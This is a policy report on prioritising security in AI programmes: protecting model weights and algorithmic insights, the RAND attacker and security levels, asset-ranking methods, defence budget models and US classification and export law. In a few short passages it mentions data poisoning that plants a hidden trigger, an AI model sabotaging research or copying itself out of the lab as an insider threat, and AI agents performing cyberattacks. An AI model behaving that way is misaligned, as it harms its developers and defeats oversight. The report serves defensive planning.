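# What to protect first in an AI programme: classified work, key people, key algorithms and open research

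## What does an AI programme have that is worth protecting?

An organisation that builds advanced AI systems has many things that rival companies, criminals and foreign intelligence services would like to have. It cannot protect them all to the same standard, because strong protection is expensive and slows research, often by restricting who may see what, on which machines and in which rooms. The people who plan security for an AI programme, in a company or a government, therefore have to choose what gets the strongest protection and what they can guard lightly or leave open.

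A fairly ordinary AI laboratory might have a file of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), a recipe for training the next model, and a team of researchers who know that recipe. It might also sell a chatbot, do contract work for a defence ministry, and have a long list of published papers. If its security staff can watch only one or two of these closely, their choice should depend on what a thief would gain from each and how capable the thief is.

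### The model and the recipe

The weights are the obvious candidate, because anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model. They are also expensive to produce. The US research organisation RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Later figures are higher, probably in part because they count more than one training run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps to itself) at hundreds of millions of dollars, and Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, refer to billions in research and development.

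Using a stolen weights file costs far less than training the model. According to RAND, the thief needs only the model's architecture (the structure that the weights fit into) and the computing power to run it. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the file itself. RAND estimated in 2024 that the computing power costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). At that price, GPT-4's reported training bill would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

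The thief also escapes the developer's monitoring and usage rules, and has no reputation or customers to lose. This matters more as models become more capable. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* recounts that it found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anyone who had copied the model's weights could have done the same once they got it running.

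But a stolen model loses value with time. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, argues that an AI capability usually gets cheaper to copy once someone has shown that it is possible, because hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and know-how spreads. The thief's advantage over someone who waits is therefore largest at the start.

The recipe is a different sort of asset. It consists of algorithmic insights: techniques or pieces of design know-how that materially improve AI systems, whether they sit in code, in documents or in someone's memory. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a sequel to RAND's study of weights, sort them by the stage at which they apply:

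- Some shape a model's design and first training. The transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, is the best-known example.
- Others come after that first training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers they prefer.
- The remainder make a finished model cheaper or better to run, for instance by storing its weights at lower numerical precision.

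One way to value such know-how is as a multiplier on computing power. Across language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved roughly every eight months. That is a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, per year, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues round to three. A developer's effective computing power can be written as E = A × C, where C is the computing it has and A is the efficiency of its methods. Stealing a full year of progress in methods roughly triples A, so the value of the theft depends on how much computing the thief has. It is worth about another 100,000 chips to a developer with 50,000, another 100 to a group with 50, and nothing to a group with none. This is a simplification, since some insights carry over to other models and hardware far better than others.

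The main difference between stealing a model and stealing an insight is that a stolen model works at once, without further research, while a stolen insight gives the thief nothing to run but can improve every model the thief builds from then on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of human feedback training: a thief who had learned the technique before its inventors published it would have gained no usable model, but would have had an advantage that compounded with each new generation. To benefit from it, the thief would have needed computers, data and capable engineers, or a buyer who had them.

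Good algorithms greatly reduced the hardware that the Chinese company DeepSeek needed, but it still needed a lot. Its V3 and R1 models came close to leading American ones on several benchmarks with roughly a tenth of the computing and budget, at least partly because of better algorithms. DeepSeek developed at least some of its methods itself. The $5.6 million it reported covered only V3's final training run, and outside analysts put the company's hardware spending at well over $500 million.

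Whether the weights or the recipe matters more to protect therefore depends on who might steal them. A criminal group, or a state with little or no AI industry, gains more from the weights. A state with large data centres and strong laboratories may gain more from the recipe. The two also overlap, because someone who holds the weights can infer some of the techniques used to make them.

### Everything else the laboratory holds

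Training data is the text, images and other material that a model learns from. Developers collect much of it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so, as RAND points out, they have less exclusive control over it. Stealing it mostly saves a thief the time and expense of gathering and cleaning it. The parts worth stealing are probably those the developer made itself.

Source code, the programs that train and run the models, is more valuable than it looks because it contains insights in working form. A thief who gets the code has less to build than one who gets only a written description of a method, and can also search the code for weaknesses to use in another break-in.

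An AI programme's people are an asset, but outsiders can also use them to gain access to it. The researchers know the recipe, including its unwritten parts, and can explain and adapt it. A rival can legally obtain some of this knowledge by hiring them. An intelligence service can also bribe or threaten them, and Gekker and colleagues list coercion of AI staff among the hostile acts for which the US government should plan a response. In this report, an insider is someone with authorised access who leaks, steals or acts under coercion.

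The laboratory sells access to the chatbot's model but tries to keep the model itself private. A customer can copy part of the model's ability without breaking in, by collecting its answers in bulk and training another model on them, which is called distillation. Customers can also learn something about the design from how fast the chatbot responds and what it does well.

Published papers need no protection because anyone can read them. Nor do weights that a developer has released, since RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model that anyone can download. A laboratory can still protect whatever it left out of its papers.

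The defence contract is harder to categorise. The model behind it may be the same one the laboratory sells to everybody. A foreign intelligence service would want what the ministry added, such as its data, its planned tasks for the model, and what it has learned about where the model fails. This information could be very valuable to an adversary while teaching them almost nothing about how to build AI.

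The information in all of these holdings is either classified, a private secret or public. Classified information is information that a government has formally marked secret because its release would damage national security. Private secrets are information that a company keeps to itself, and the law protects them as trade secrets only while the owner takes reasonable steps to keep them secret. Public information is open to anyone and cannot be made secret again.

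### Theft, sabotage and loss of service

Theft is only one threat to an AI programme. Security specialists separate three aims: confidentiality (outsiders do not get the information), integrity (nobody tampers with it) and availability (the system works when its owner needs it). An attacker can damage integrity without stealing anything by slipping poisoned examples into the training data, so that the finished model misbehaves on a hidden cue, or damage availability by cutting the power to a data centre. A *threat model* written for a proposed standard against the most capable state attackers covers all three aims. It also counts an AI model that tries to sabotage research, or to copy itself out of the laboratory, as a kind of insider.

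The aims of preventing loss and preventing theft can conflict. Spare copies of the weights protect a laboratory against loss, but each copy is one more thing to steal, and RAND lists extra, less secure copies of sensitive data among the routes a thief can use.

What follows deals mainly with theft, as both RAND studies do, because that is where the choice between guarding and sharing is sharpest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025, although intruders had got into other systems at leading AI companies, including Microsoft's email. This is limited reassurance, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public.

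### Five levels of attacker

Whether an AI programme is secure depends on who might attack it. RAND worked with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and defined five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Each level describes the most an attacker can bring to a single operation.

| Level | People | Time | Budget | Starting position | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
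| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own attack tools, no access | Individual hackers, skilled groups on low-priority jobs |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; an insider has fewer resources but real access | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled staff |
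| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, state interception of communications | Leading state groups, many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades | The top priorities of the most capable states |

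Because the scale grades operations, one country can appear at two levels. The top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. Whether a laboratory faces OC4 or OC5 therefore depends on how much a government wants what it has. RAND acknowledges that OC3 is an odd mixture. It groups a ten-person criminal team with a single disgruntled employee because it judges that defending against either takes a comparable investment.

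The dollar figures date from 2024 and are now out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reused a set of practice hacking challenges from an earlier RAND study, in which people with eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025 had almost never solved the harder ones. Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs, solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that took no hacking knowledge to write. No defender was trying to stop the attacks, and AI helps defenders too, so the result does not mean that every amateur can now do what a crime syndicate can. It does suggest that $1,000 now buys more than RAND assumed for its first level. The definitions of the levels mostly still hold, because they compare an operation to what a given number of skilled people could do, but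 who can reach each level is changing.

Each security level has the same number as the attacker it should stop. A level 3 system can likely thwart an OC3 operation. RAND words the top of the scale more cautiously, describing a level 5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations. RAND's studies also list measures for each level, but they define the level by what the system can stop. The levels run from WSL1 to WSL5 (weight security level) for model weights and from ISL1 to ISL5 (insight security level) for algorithmic insights.

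AI companies have adopted the scale, at least loosely. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's numbers for its own security levels, matching RAND's goals but not its lists of measures. It originally set level 2 for models that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the company's reasoning that the people such a model would help most are unlikely to be able to carry out an OC3 theft. That reasoning doesn't account for a more capable thief stealing the file and passing it on. In April 2026 the company moved to a "Security Level 2+", which, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

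*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter analysis from 2026, rates the leading companies' current protection as broadly equivalent to level 3. If that outside estimate is right, the companies can hold off criminals and most insiders but not a routine operation by a leading intelligence service.

A laboratory can set different security levels for its model weights and its insights, as long as the models that embody an insight are suitably protected. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of an organisation that thinks spies are more likely to target its weights, and so aims for WSL4 for the weights while keeping its insights at ISL2.

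## How do planners decide what to guard first?

A laboratory that aims for WSL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights has already decided to give the weights priority. Planners in US defence and intelligence agencies routinely make such decisions and have written procedures that an AI programme could adapt. These procedures mostly help with identifying what matters, and less with dividing the budget. Economists have studied that problem separately, including the case where an attacker can see what is well guarded and go elsewhere.

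### Crown Jewels Analysis

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, developed Crown Jewels Analysis to find the few assets an organisation cannot do its job without. In its systems engineering guide, MITRE calls complete protection against cyber attack unrealistic and advises planners to make sure the most important work can continue during an attack.

Kertzner, Carter and Hahn (2022), in *Crown Jewels Analysis (CJA) for Industrial Control Systems (ICS)*, describe the procedure for the computers that run power grids, refineries and cooling plants. Planners draw a map with four layers, working downwards. For an AI laboratory, the layers might look like this:

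1. Mission objectives are the outcomes the organisation exists to produce, such as a better model every year.
2. Operational tasks are what people and machines must do to meet an objective, such as keeping a training run going for months.
3. System functions are what each task relies on, such as scheduling jobs and checking who is logging in.
4. Assets are the particular servers, network equipment and software that provide each function.

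The planners learn about most of the dependencies by interviewing managers, operators, engineers and technicians, because often nobody in the organisation understands them all. These experts also rate how badly the loss of each item would affect the item above it, on a four-level scale: total mission failure, significant degradation, a partial loss that staff can work around, and little or no loss. The planners turn the ratings into weights for each link, rank the assets, and simulate the failure of one or more of them to see which objectives fail. In one of Kertzner and colleagues' examples, the gateway between an electricity company's office network and its control network breaks down. Operators can then no longer monitor distribution properly, which makes it harder to supply power safely.

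The result is a dependency map and a ranked list. The assets whose failure could make an objective fail are the crown jewels, and they get the first detailed security audits. MITRE (2021), in a version for healthcare, notes that organisations already know many of their crown jewels, but the analysis also reveals unexpected ones. In an AI laboratory, an unexpected one might be an ordinary system such as the login server, if both the training runs and the security of the weights depend on it.

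The ranking depends heavily on which objectives the planners write down. Crown jewels are defined in terms of mission failure, but a laboratory whose weights have been copied still has its own copy and can carry on training and selling as before. Planners who listed only "train models" and "serve customers" would probably back up the weights but not treat them as secret. To account for theft, they would have to add an objective such as keeping the model out of a rival state's hands. The ranking also leaves out who might attack and how, which MITRE covers in a separate threat assessment before choosing countermeasures.

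### Critical program information

The US Department of Defense starts from military advantage. Its Instruction 5200.39, *Critical Program Information (CPI) Identification and Protection* (2015), defines critical program information as the elements of a US capability that give US forces a technical advantage and whose compromise would undermine US military pre-eminence. Its examples include software algorithms.

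The Defense Acquisition University trains the department's procurement staff. Its *Critical Program Information Risk Assessment* divides the work into identifying critical information, assessing the risk to it and protecting it. To identify it, staff compare US and foreign technology, look for areas where the United States has a significant lead, and check what other programmes have already designated. They then break their own system into the smallest parts they can and pick out those that exceed a set level of performance. One rough test is whether a technique is unique to the US government or industry, has no substitute, and is critical to the system's performance. The programme manager and a more senior official approve either a list of critical information or a formal decision that the system contains none.

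Much sensitive material fails this test. DAU excludes personal data, financial information, known weaknesses in the system, and unmodified commercial products. A defence ministry could therefore list an algorithm it had developed itself, but not a language model it had bought off the shelf, however valuable that model was.

For each item on the list, staff assess three factors:

- Consequence is the effect of a compromise on US military advantage, together with the time and resources needed to regain that advantage.
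- Exposure is the likelihood that an adversary gets hold of the finished item, through battlefield loss or export.
- Threat is an adversary's interest in the information and its skill in obtaining it, which the Defense Intelligence Agency assesses.

Together these give a level of risk, which determines how much protection the item gets. The department's country-by-country threat assessments also rate a state's "ability to assimilate" a technology. For AI insights, that ability would depend largely on the state's data centres.

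Consequence is probably the hardest factor to judge. To estimate how long regaining a lead would take, planners have to guess how soon a rival would have made the same discovery anyway. Exposure is easier, because DAU tells programmes to assume the highest level unless they can show otherwise. But the exposure measure was designed for equipment that can fall into enemy hands, so an AI laboratory would need to consider the chance of a break-in or a dishonest employee instead.

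The department also requires "horizontal protection", meaning that programmes with similar critical information protect it to an equivalent level. If two programmes share an algorithm, a spy could otherwise steal it from the less protected one. The programmes need not use the same measures, but they should agree on how much risk to accept.

Lists like this also go out of date. DAU advises programmes to check throughout a system's life whether each item still belongs. The planned rewrite of the instruction presented in Woods (2023) included explicit responsibilities to revalidate designations and remove them where appropriate. However, in September 2026 the Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, the department's official list under its new name, still showed the 2015 instruction, last amended in October 2020. An AI programme would need to prune its list more often than a missile programme, since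 someone else may publish a secret technique within months.

### The operations-security cycle

Operations security (OPSEC) is about what an adversary can learn or piece together from an organisation's information. *Understanding OPSEC* (2023), a bulletin from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, describes it as a repeating cycle of steps. US military doctrine in *Joint Publication 3-13.3* follows the same steps.

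Planners begin by listing their critical information, which is anything that would help an adversary if it got out, either by itself or in combination with other things. It need not be classified. An AI laboratory's job adverts, chip orders and electricity contracts might together tell a rival when its next big training run will start, even if none of them is secret. The planners then ask who has both the intent and the capability to cause harm, and where their own protection is weak. They combine the answers into a level of risk:

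risk = threat × vulnerability × impact

Finally, planners choose countermeasures, many of which cost little or nothing. ODNI gives the example of a business that keeps its clients' personal data on outdated systems that hackers have already tried to enter. The business could encrypt the files, require a second login step and train its staff.

The multiplication looks more precise than it is. Suppose a laboratory scores each factor from 1 to 5. A valuable, well-guarded asset that spies badly want (5 × 1 × 4) and a minor, poorly guarded one that few people want (2 × 5 × 2) both score 20, although they call for quite different responses. ODNI warns that the equation has many nuances and that planners should weigh each threat against specific vulnerabilities. The score also doesn't determine how much risk is too much. The US Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA) leaves that to a senior leader,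 whose view of acceptable risk justifies countermeasures, and planners then consider the cost, time and effort of each one.

The formula also wrongly treats the threat as fixed. A thief who finds the weights well protected may go after the insights instead, so spending on one asset changes the threat to the others.

### Dividing a budget against a thief who chooses

A simple model takes this into account. Suppose an asset is worth v to a thief, and the laboratory spends c on protecting it. Let the thief's chance of success be e^(−kc), where k measures how effective the spending is. With k = 1, the first unit of spending cuts the chance from 100% to about 37%, and the next cuts it to about 14%. The thief's expected gain from that asset is:

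gain = v × e^(−kc)

The thief looks at every asset and strikes the one with the largest expected gain. The laboratory spends its fixed budget to make that largest gain as small as possible.

If one asset offers more than the rest, the laboratory can improve matters by moving a little money to it from a defended asset that offers less. It can keep doing this until every defended asset offers the thief the same gain, T. Setting v × e^(−kc) equal to T and solving for c gives the spending on each defended asset:

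c = ln(v/T) / k

Planners spend nothing on protecting an asset worth less than a threshold, T, because a thief already has better targets. They set T so that total spending equals the budget.

A planner might value the model weights at 100, the algorithmic insights at 60, product code at 20 and office files at 5. These numbers are invented only to show how the method works.

| Case | Weights (100) | Insights (60) | Product code (20) | Office files (5) | Thief's best expected gain, T |
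|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of 2, k = 1 | 1.26 | 0.74 | 0 | 0 | 28.5 |
| Budget of 4, k = 1 | 2.04 | 1.53 | 0.43 | 0 | 13.0 |
| Budget of 2, spending on insights half as effective | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 36.5 |

With a budget of 2, the laboratory defends only the weights and the insights. It leaves the product code unguarded because the code is worth only 20 to a thief, who can still expect 28.5 from attacking a defended asset. If the laboratory had spread the money evenly over all four assets, the thief could have expected 60.7 from the weights. Spending everything on the weights would hardly have been better, since the thief would have taken the unguarded insights, worth 60.

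Planners protect assets in an order set by the assets' values. The first 0.51 of any budget goes to the weights alone. Insights get a share once the budget passes 0.51, product code once it passes 2.71, and office files once it passes 6.87.

In the last row of the table, money spent on protecting insights becomes half as effective. The laboratory should then spend more on protecting them, because they have become the easier target. A manager who put money only where it worked best would mistakenly spend less.

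The result also depends on who is attacking. A strong intelligence service can get past defences that would stop a criminal gang, so k is lower. If k falls to 0.1 for every asset, the whole budget of 2 should go to the weights, and the attacker still has an 82% chance of stealing them. A small budget against a very capable attacker should therefore be concentrated on a few assets, but even those will not be much safer.

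### When the planner does not know what the thief wants

The model above assumes that the laboratory knows what each asset is worth to the thief. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) drops that assumption. Bier (2005) describes the model in an earlier summary with the same title. The attacker has private values for each target, and the defender has only a probability distribution over those values. The defender, who has its own view of how harmful each loss would be, spends on defences first. The attacker sees the defences and strikes the target with the highest product of value and chance of success.

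The defender may still rationally leave a target unprotected, even if an attack there is certain to succeed. This is most likely when the budget is tight and the targets differ widely in value. Bier contrasts this with US anti-terrorism grants of the time, which guaranteed every state 0.75% of the total regardless of risk. A programme meant for the cities at greatest risk grew from seven cities to 80 within about a year. Something similar could easily happen inside a company if every department head wants their own work on the protected list.

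A target can also be too secure, because thieves who cannot reach it turn to other assets, one of which may matter more to the defender. Bier finds that a defender who cannot improve a weak spot might do better to waste money than to spend it on an asset that is already very safe. For example, if a laboratory locks down the weights of an ageing model but leaves its notes for the next one on a shared drive, it makes the notes more likely to be stolen.

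The number of targets also matters. If a defender has N targets that look alike, each has a 1/N chance of attack, while the cost of defending each stays the same. When N is large enough, no target is worth defending individually. But if one target is more likely to attract an attack than the others, the defender should spend as if it were the only one. Model weights are closer to the single-target case, since they sit in a few large files. A laboratory may have hundreds of insights, so guarding them one at a time could be a poor use of money.

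Separate defenders tend to overspend in this model, because each gains by pushing the attacker towards somebody else. AI companies with models of similar quality are in roughly this position. One company's extra security protects that company but does much less for the public if a thief can get an equivalent model from a competitor. A central planner, such as a government, would look at the weakest holder of the same technology, which is also the argument for horizontal protection.

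Bier and colleagues also assume that the attacker strikes only if the expected gain exceeds an opportunity cost, such as the price of mounting the attack, the expected retaliation, or the value of attacking someone else. As this opportunity cost rises from a low level, defences become more worthwhile because they can now deter the attack altogether. Once it is high, attacks are rare and defences are less useful. For an AI thief, the alternatives might include waiting for the capability to get cheaper or copying part of it through distillation. As these alternatives improve, heavy spending against theft becomes harder to justify.

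Surprisingly, the defender does better by announcing its defences, because this steers the attacker towards less damaging targets. Bier notes that this result assumes the attacker already knows where the valuable things are, and that protection comes in small, divisible amounts. Neither assumption is safe in AI. An intruder may not know which of a thousand servers holds the weights, and an unusually well-guarded one would be a strong hint. In such cases, Bier sees a role for secrecy and for decoys that look valuable.

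In a later paper also titled *Choosing what to protect*, Hausken points out that Bier and colleagues do not model the attacker's effort. In Hausken's model, an attack's success depends on both sides' resources. This fits AI better, since a government can raise an operation from OC4 to OC5 if it wants the target enough.

Rough guesses of the values are still fairly useful for dividing a budget. Multiplying every value by ten doesn't change the split, because it depends only on the ratios between the values, and even those enter through a logarithm. In the worked example with a budget of 2, doubling the value of insights from 60 to 120 moves only 0.35 units of spending from the weights to the insights. But if the insights were really worth 100 to the thief, the split based on 60 would leave the thief an expected gain of 47.5, compared with 36.8 if the laboratory had known the true value.

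Planners can also avoid asking experts for exact numbers. Wang and Bier (2012), in *Optimal Defensive Allocations in the Face of Uncertain Terrorist Preferences*, asked only for partial rankings and used them to infer how much terrorists might value different features of a target. An AI programme could do the same with intelligence analysts, who may find it easier to rank what a certain state wants, such as training methods above model weights, than to put numbers on it. However, the results would reflect only the analysts' beliefs, and the analysts could all be wrong in the same direction.

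### Thieves who take more than one thing

In both models, the attacker can hit only one target. Bier's reason is that one attack might use up the attacker's resources or lead to capture. That may well be true of a terrorist cell, but a spy service that has got into a laboratory's network can copy the weights, code and research notes in the same operation, and come back next year.

If the thief can try to steal everything, the laboratory should minimise the sum of the expected losses instead of the largest one. When spending is equally effective everywhere, the best split is the same as before, so the first two rows of the table stay the same, but the third changes. When spending on insights is half as effective, the laboratory should now put 1.47 into the weights and only 0.53 into the insights, whereas the single-target model split spending about evenly. The laboratory no longer gains anything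 by making the weakest target less attractive to the thief, so it should spend where it can prevent the most loss. A planner therefore has to decide which sort of thief is more likely before deciding what to do about assets that are hard to protect.

Adding up the assets' separate values is also too crude, because the assets are linked. Weights and insights overlap, so a thief who has both gains less than the sum of their separate values. Other combinations are worth more than the sum, such as weights and the code needed to run them efficiently.

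Some assets matter mainly because they give a thief access to others. The office files in the example were worth 5 and got no protection. Suppose they contain passwords that give the thief a 40% chance of reaching the weights by a route that bypasses the other defences. They are then worth 5 + 0.4 × 100 = 45 to the thief, more than twice the value of the product code. With a budget of 2, the laboratory should now spend about 0.30 on them, and T rises from 28.5 to 33.2. Planners who rank assets only by their own value would miss this. The dependency maps in Crown Jewels Analysis can reveal it if planners trace routes to theft as well as routes to failure.

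Links can also help the defender, because some measures protect several assets at once. If the laboratory spent its 2 units on a shared control, such as a better login system, that protected every asset as well as separate measures would, the thief's best expected gain would fall to 13.5. The shared control beats separate protection as long as it is at least 63% as effective. Real measures may not be that effective against a capable state, and this uncertainty also bears on whether to defend a narrow core at all.

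### How much to spend in total

The allocation model takes the budget as given. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a company should spend to protect a single "information set", such as a customer list or a strategic plan. Farrow (2016), in *Defining Losses in the Gordon and Loeb Model*, interprets the term broadly enough to cover algorithms and intellectual property, so it would include an AI company's weights and insights.

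Let L be the loss from a breach multiplied by the chance that someone attempts one, and let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds if the company spends nothing more. The expected loss is then pL. Spending z reduces the chance of success from p to S(z), and the company chooses z to maximise its net benefit:

(p − S(z)) × L − z

It should stop spending when another dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly a dollar.

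Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is that for two broad families of S(z), the company should never spend more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. The exponential formula from the allocation model, S(z) = p × e^(−kz), shows why. The best amount to spend is z = ln(kpL)/k. As a share of the expected loss, this is ln(x)/x, where x = kpL. The share is zero when x is 1, peaks at 1/e when x is about 2.72, and then falls, because protection costs too much for what it saves when x is small, while a little money removes most of the risk when x is large.

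For many curves the limit is lower. In one of Gordon and Loeb's cases, a breach would cost the company $400,000 and is certain without further spending, but spending $100,000 would halve the risk. The company should spend exactly $100,000, or 25% of its expected loss.

They also found that the most vulnerable information does not always warrant the most spending. In one of their families, protection becomes less effective as information becomes more vulnerable, so spending is worthwhile only in the middle of the range. In their example, with the same loss of $400,000, that means p between roughly 0.1 and 0.7. A training technique that hundreds of current and former employees know could easily be above that range.

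The 37% figure has become a rule of thumb, but it depends on strong assumptions. Gordon and Loeb assume that the company is indifferent to risk and faces a single threat, which its spending does not deter. They also assume that protection has no fixed costs and that the first dollar does the most good. They explicitly exclude catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets, and they do not model one investment that protects several linked information sets.

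Gordon and Loeb left open whether the limit holds for every curve that meets their general conditions. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* shows that it does not, giving curves within those conditions for which the best spending comes close to 50% of the expected loss. When a technical smoothness requirement is relaxed, the best spending can come arbitrarily close to 100%. Hausken had already published other counterexamples, though these departed further from the original model.

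On Willemson's curves, each extra dollar removes a growing percentage of the remaining risk, until at some price almost none is left. In Gordon and Loeb's two families of curves, the percentage stays constant or shrinks, and the 37% limit holds for any curve of that kind. Loeb still recommends the limit for "a wide range of circumstances", citing later work by the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov that generalised the result.

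It isn't clear which curve describes how an AI laboratory's risk falls as it spends more on security. Ordinary measures such as better passwords and staff training probably give diminishing returns. Defence against a leading intelligence service may improve only in large steps, since a half-finished isolated network might stop almost no attackers at that level. Such steps are fixed costs. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that fixed costs can raise the share of the expected loss that is worth spending on security, or make any spending pointless.

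Unlike the split, the total also depends on the actual dollar losses. Suppose a company thinks there is a one in three chance that its model will be stolen, and that the theft would cost it $300 million in lost sales. Its expected loss is $100 million, so the rule would cap its spending at about $37 million. If it has overestimated the loss by a factor of ten, the cap should be about $3.7 million. The company's loss is also only part of the damage. If the thief used the model to attack hospitals or power grids, the victims would suffer most of the harm. The company's calculation leaves that harm out, so a budget that is right for its shareholders could be far too small for the country.

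## What can a government classify, and what stays in company hands?

The US government normally cannot classify a company's most dangerous secrets, even if the security budget that suits the company's shareholders is too small for the country. Classification protects the government's own information, and private companies own most of the leading AI work. The government therefore has to use narrower laws, contracts and, increasingly, informal requests.

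### The US test for classified information

A presidential order sets the rules, the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). It is still in force: the government's Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the system, described it as the source of the classification rules in ISOO's *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026). An official can classify information only if all of these conditions hold:

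- **Authority:** the official has written authority to classify.
- **Ownership:** the US government owns the information, produced it, had someone produce it, or controls it.
- **Subject:** the information belongs to one of eight listed areas, which include weapons, intelligence, cryptology, and scientific or technological matters relating to national security.
- **Damage:** the official decides that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe that damage.

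The expected damage also sets the classification level. Information is Confidential if its release would cause damage, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be "exceptionally grave".

Suppose a private laboratory discovers a training technique that would save a rival state a year of research. The technique probably meets the subject condition, and an official could easily describe the damage. But the company's researchers found it with the company's money and computers, so it fails the ownership condition, however dangerous it is. The order even defines "information" as knowledge that the government owns, controls or had produced.

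"Controls" is the least clear word in the test. If the laboratory sends a description of its technique to an intelligence agency, the agency controls its own copy and can probably classify its own analysis. It is much less clear that the agency could then stop the laboratory from using or publishing the original, which did not come from the government.

Officials must not classify even the government's own information if there is significant doubt about the need to. They also must not use classification to restrain competition, or apply it to basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security. NSDD-189, a 1985 presidential directive, leaves federally funded fundamental research unrestricted unless the government classifies it.

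The system is also slow compared with AI research. If officials cannot pick an earlier date, they normally set declassification for ten years ahead, and they can extend that to 25 years. A training technique may be worthless to a rival long before then. People with authorised access can challenge a classification they think is wrong, but the final appeals panel had more than 1,200 cases waiting in August 2026. According to ISOO, more than half of those cases reached the panel because an agency had missed a deadline.

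### Work done for the government

Private work usually becomes classified through a contract, because the company is then producing information for the government. In the earlier example of a laboratory with a defence contract, the ministry could classify whatever it had added to the commercial model. A contractor may produce information it thinks should be classified but has no authority to classify. Under the executive order, it must protect the information and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide.

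The weights can be more complicated. Under the order, "generating in new form" information that is already classified is a kind of classification, and the new material carries the original markings. If a laboratory trained a special version of its model on classified reports, the new weights would probably be classified too, since the model might reproduce the reports' contents, but the original weights would not be. The laboratory could then have two almost identical files, one in a government-approved facility and the other on its commercial servers. Lawmakers have noticed the problem, at least in outline. The House intelligence bill for 2026 had a section on harmonising policies for training AI on classified data, according to the contents list on Bill Sponsor, a site that tracks legislation.

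A contract also lets the government require security clearances. A clearance is an official decision, made after a background check, that a person may see classified information. With rare exceptions, only US citizens can get one. But a company can turn down the contract, and these rules don't cover work done outside it.

### Nuclear data and patent applications

The US government has two established ways to impose secrecy on work it did not pay for, but both are too narrow to cover most AI research.

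Executive Order 13526 leaves nuclear secrets to the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. That law defines "restricted data" as data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as enriched uranium, and the use of that material to produce energy. The definition applies no matter who owns the data so, as the government reads it, a private physicist's new bomb design is secret as soon as the physicist thinks of it. Courts have rarely tested this idea, which lawyers call "born secret". In 1979 the government got an injunction to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case after other publications printed similar information.

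An AI model that could work out nuclear weapon designs might produce restricted data in its answers. Its training recipe would not be restricted data, because the recipe is not about nuclear weapons or materials. Congress could write a similar law for AI, but deciding what it should cover would be much harder. Few businesses need to know how to build a bomb, while thousands use the same basic training methods as the leading laboratories.

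The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 requires the Patent Office to withhold a patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret if a defence agency decides that publishing the application would harm national security. The order lasts up to a year at a time, and the agency can renew it. It can cover an invention in which the government has no property interest, although the inventor can claim compensation.

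A government can issue a secrecy order only if someone applies for a patent. Patents normally require public disclosure, so a laboratory that wants to hide a training technique has a good reason not to apply.

### Export controls

Export controls reach further into private research. The US Commerce Department can require a licence before anyone sends a listed technology abroad, whoever owns it. It also treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. A control on a training method could therefore stop a laboratory from sharing the method with some of its employees.

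These controls generally exclude published information and fundamental research intended for publication. The government may therefore be able to restrict who receives a technique that a company keeps private, but the ordinary controls no longer apply once the company publishes it. Export law can help a company keep a secret, but it is much less useful for stopping a company that wants to share.

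In January 2025 the Biden administration extended export controls to model weights for the first time, as part of its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and developers would have needed a licence to send their weights to most of the world. It excluded published weights, and closed models less powerful than the best open ones, because controlling those would have achieved little.

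The rule never took full effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. It promised a replacement, but its main order on frontier models (the most capable ones), signed in June 2026, instead set up a voluntary process for testing models before release. The order did not restore the general licence requirement for weights. In December, VandeHei (2026) wrote in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the laboratories "police themselves" on security.

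### What a company has to do to keep a trade secret

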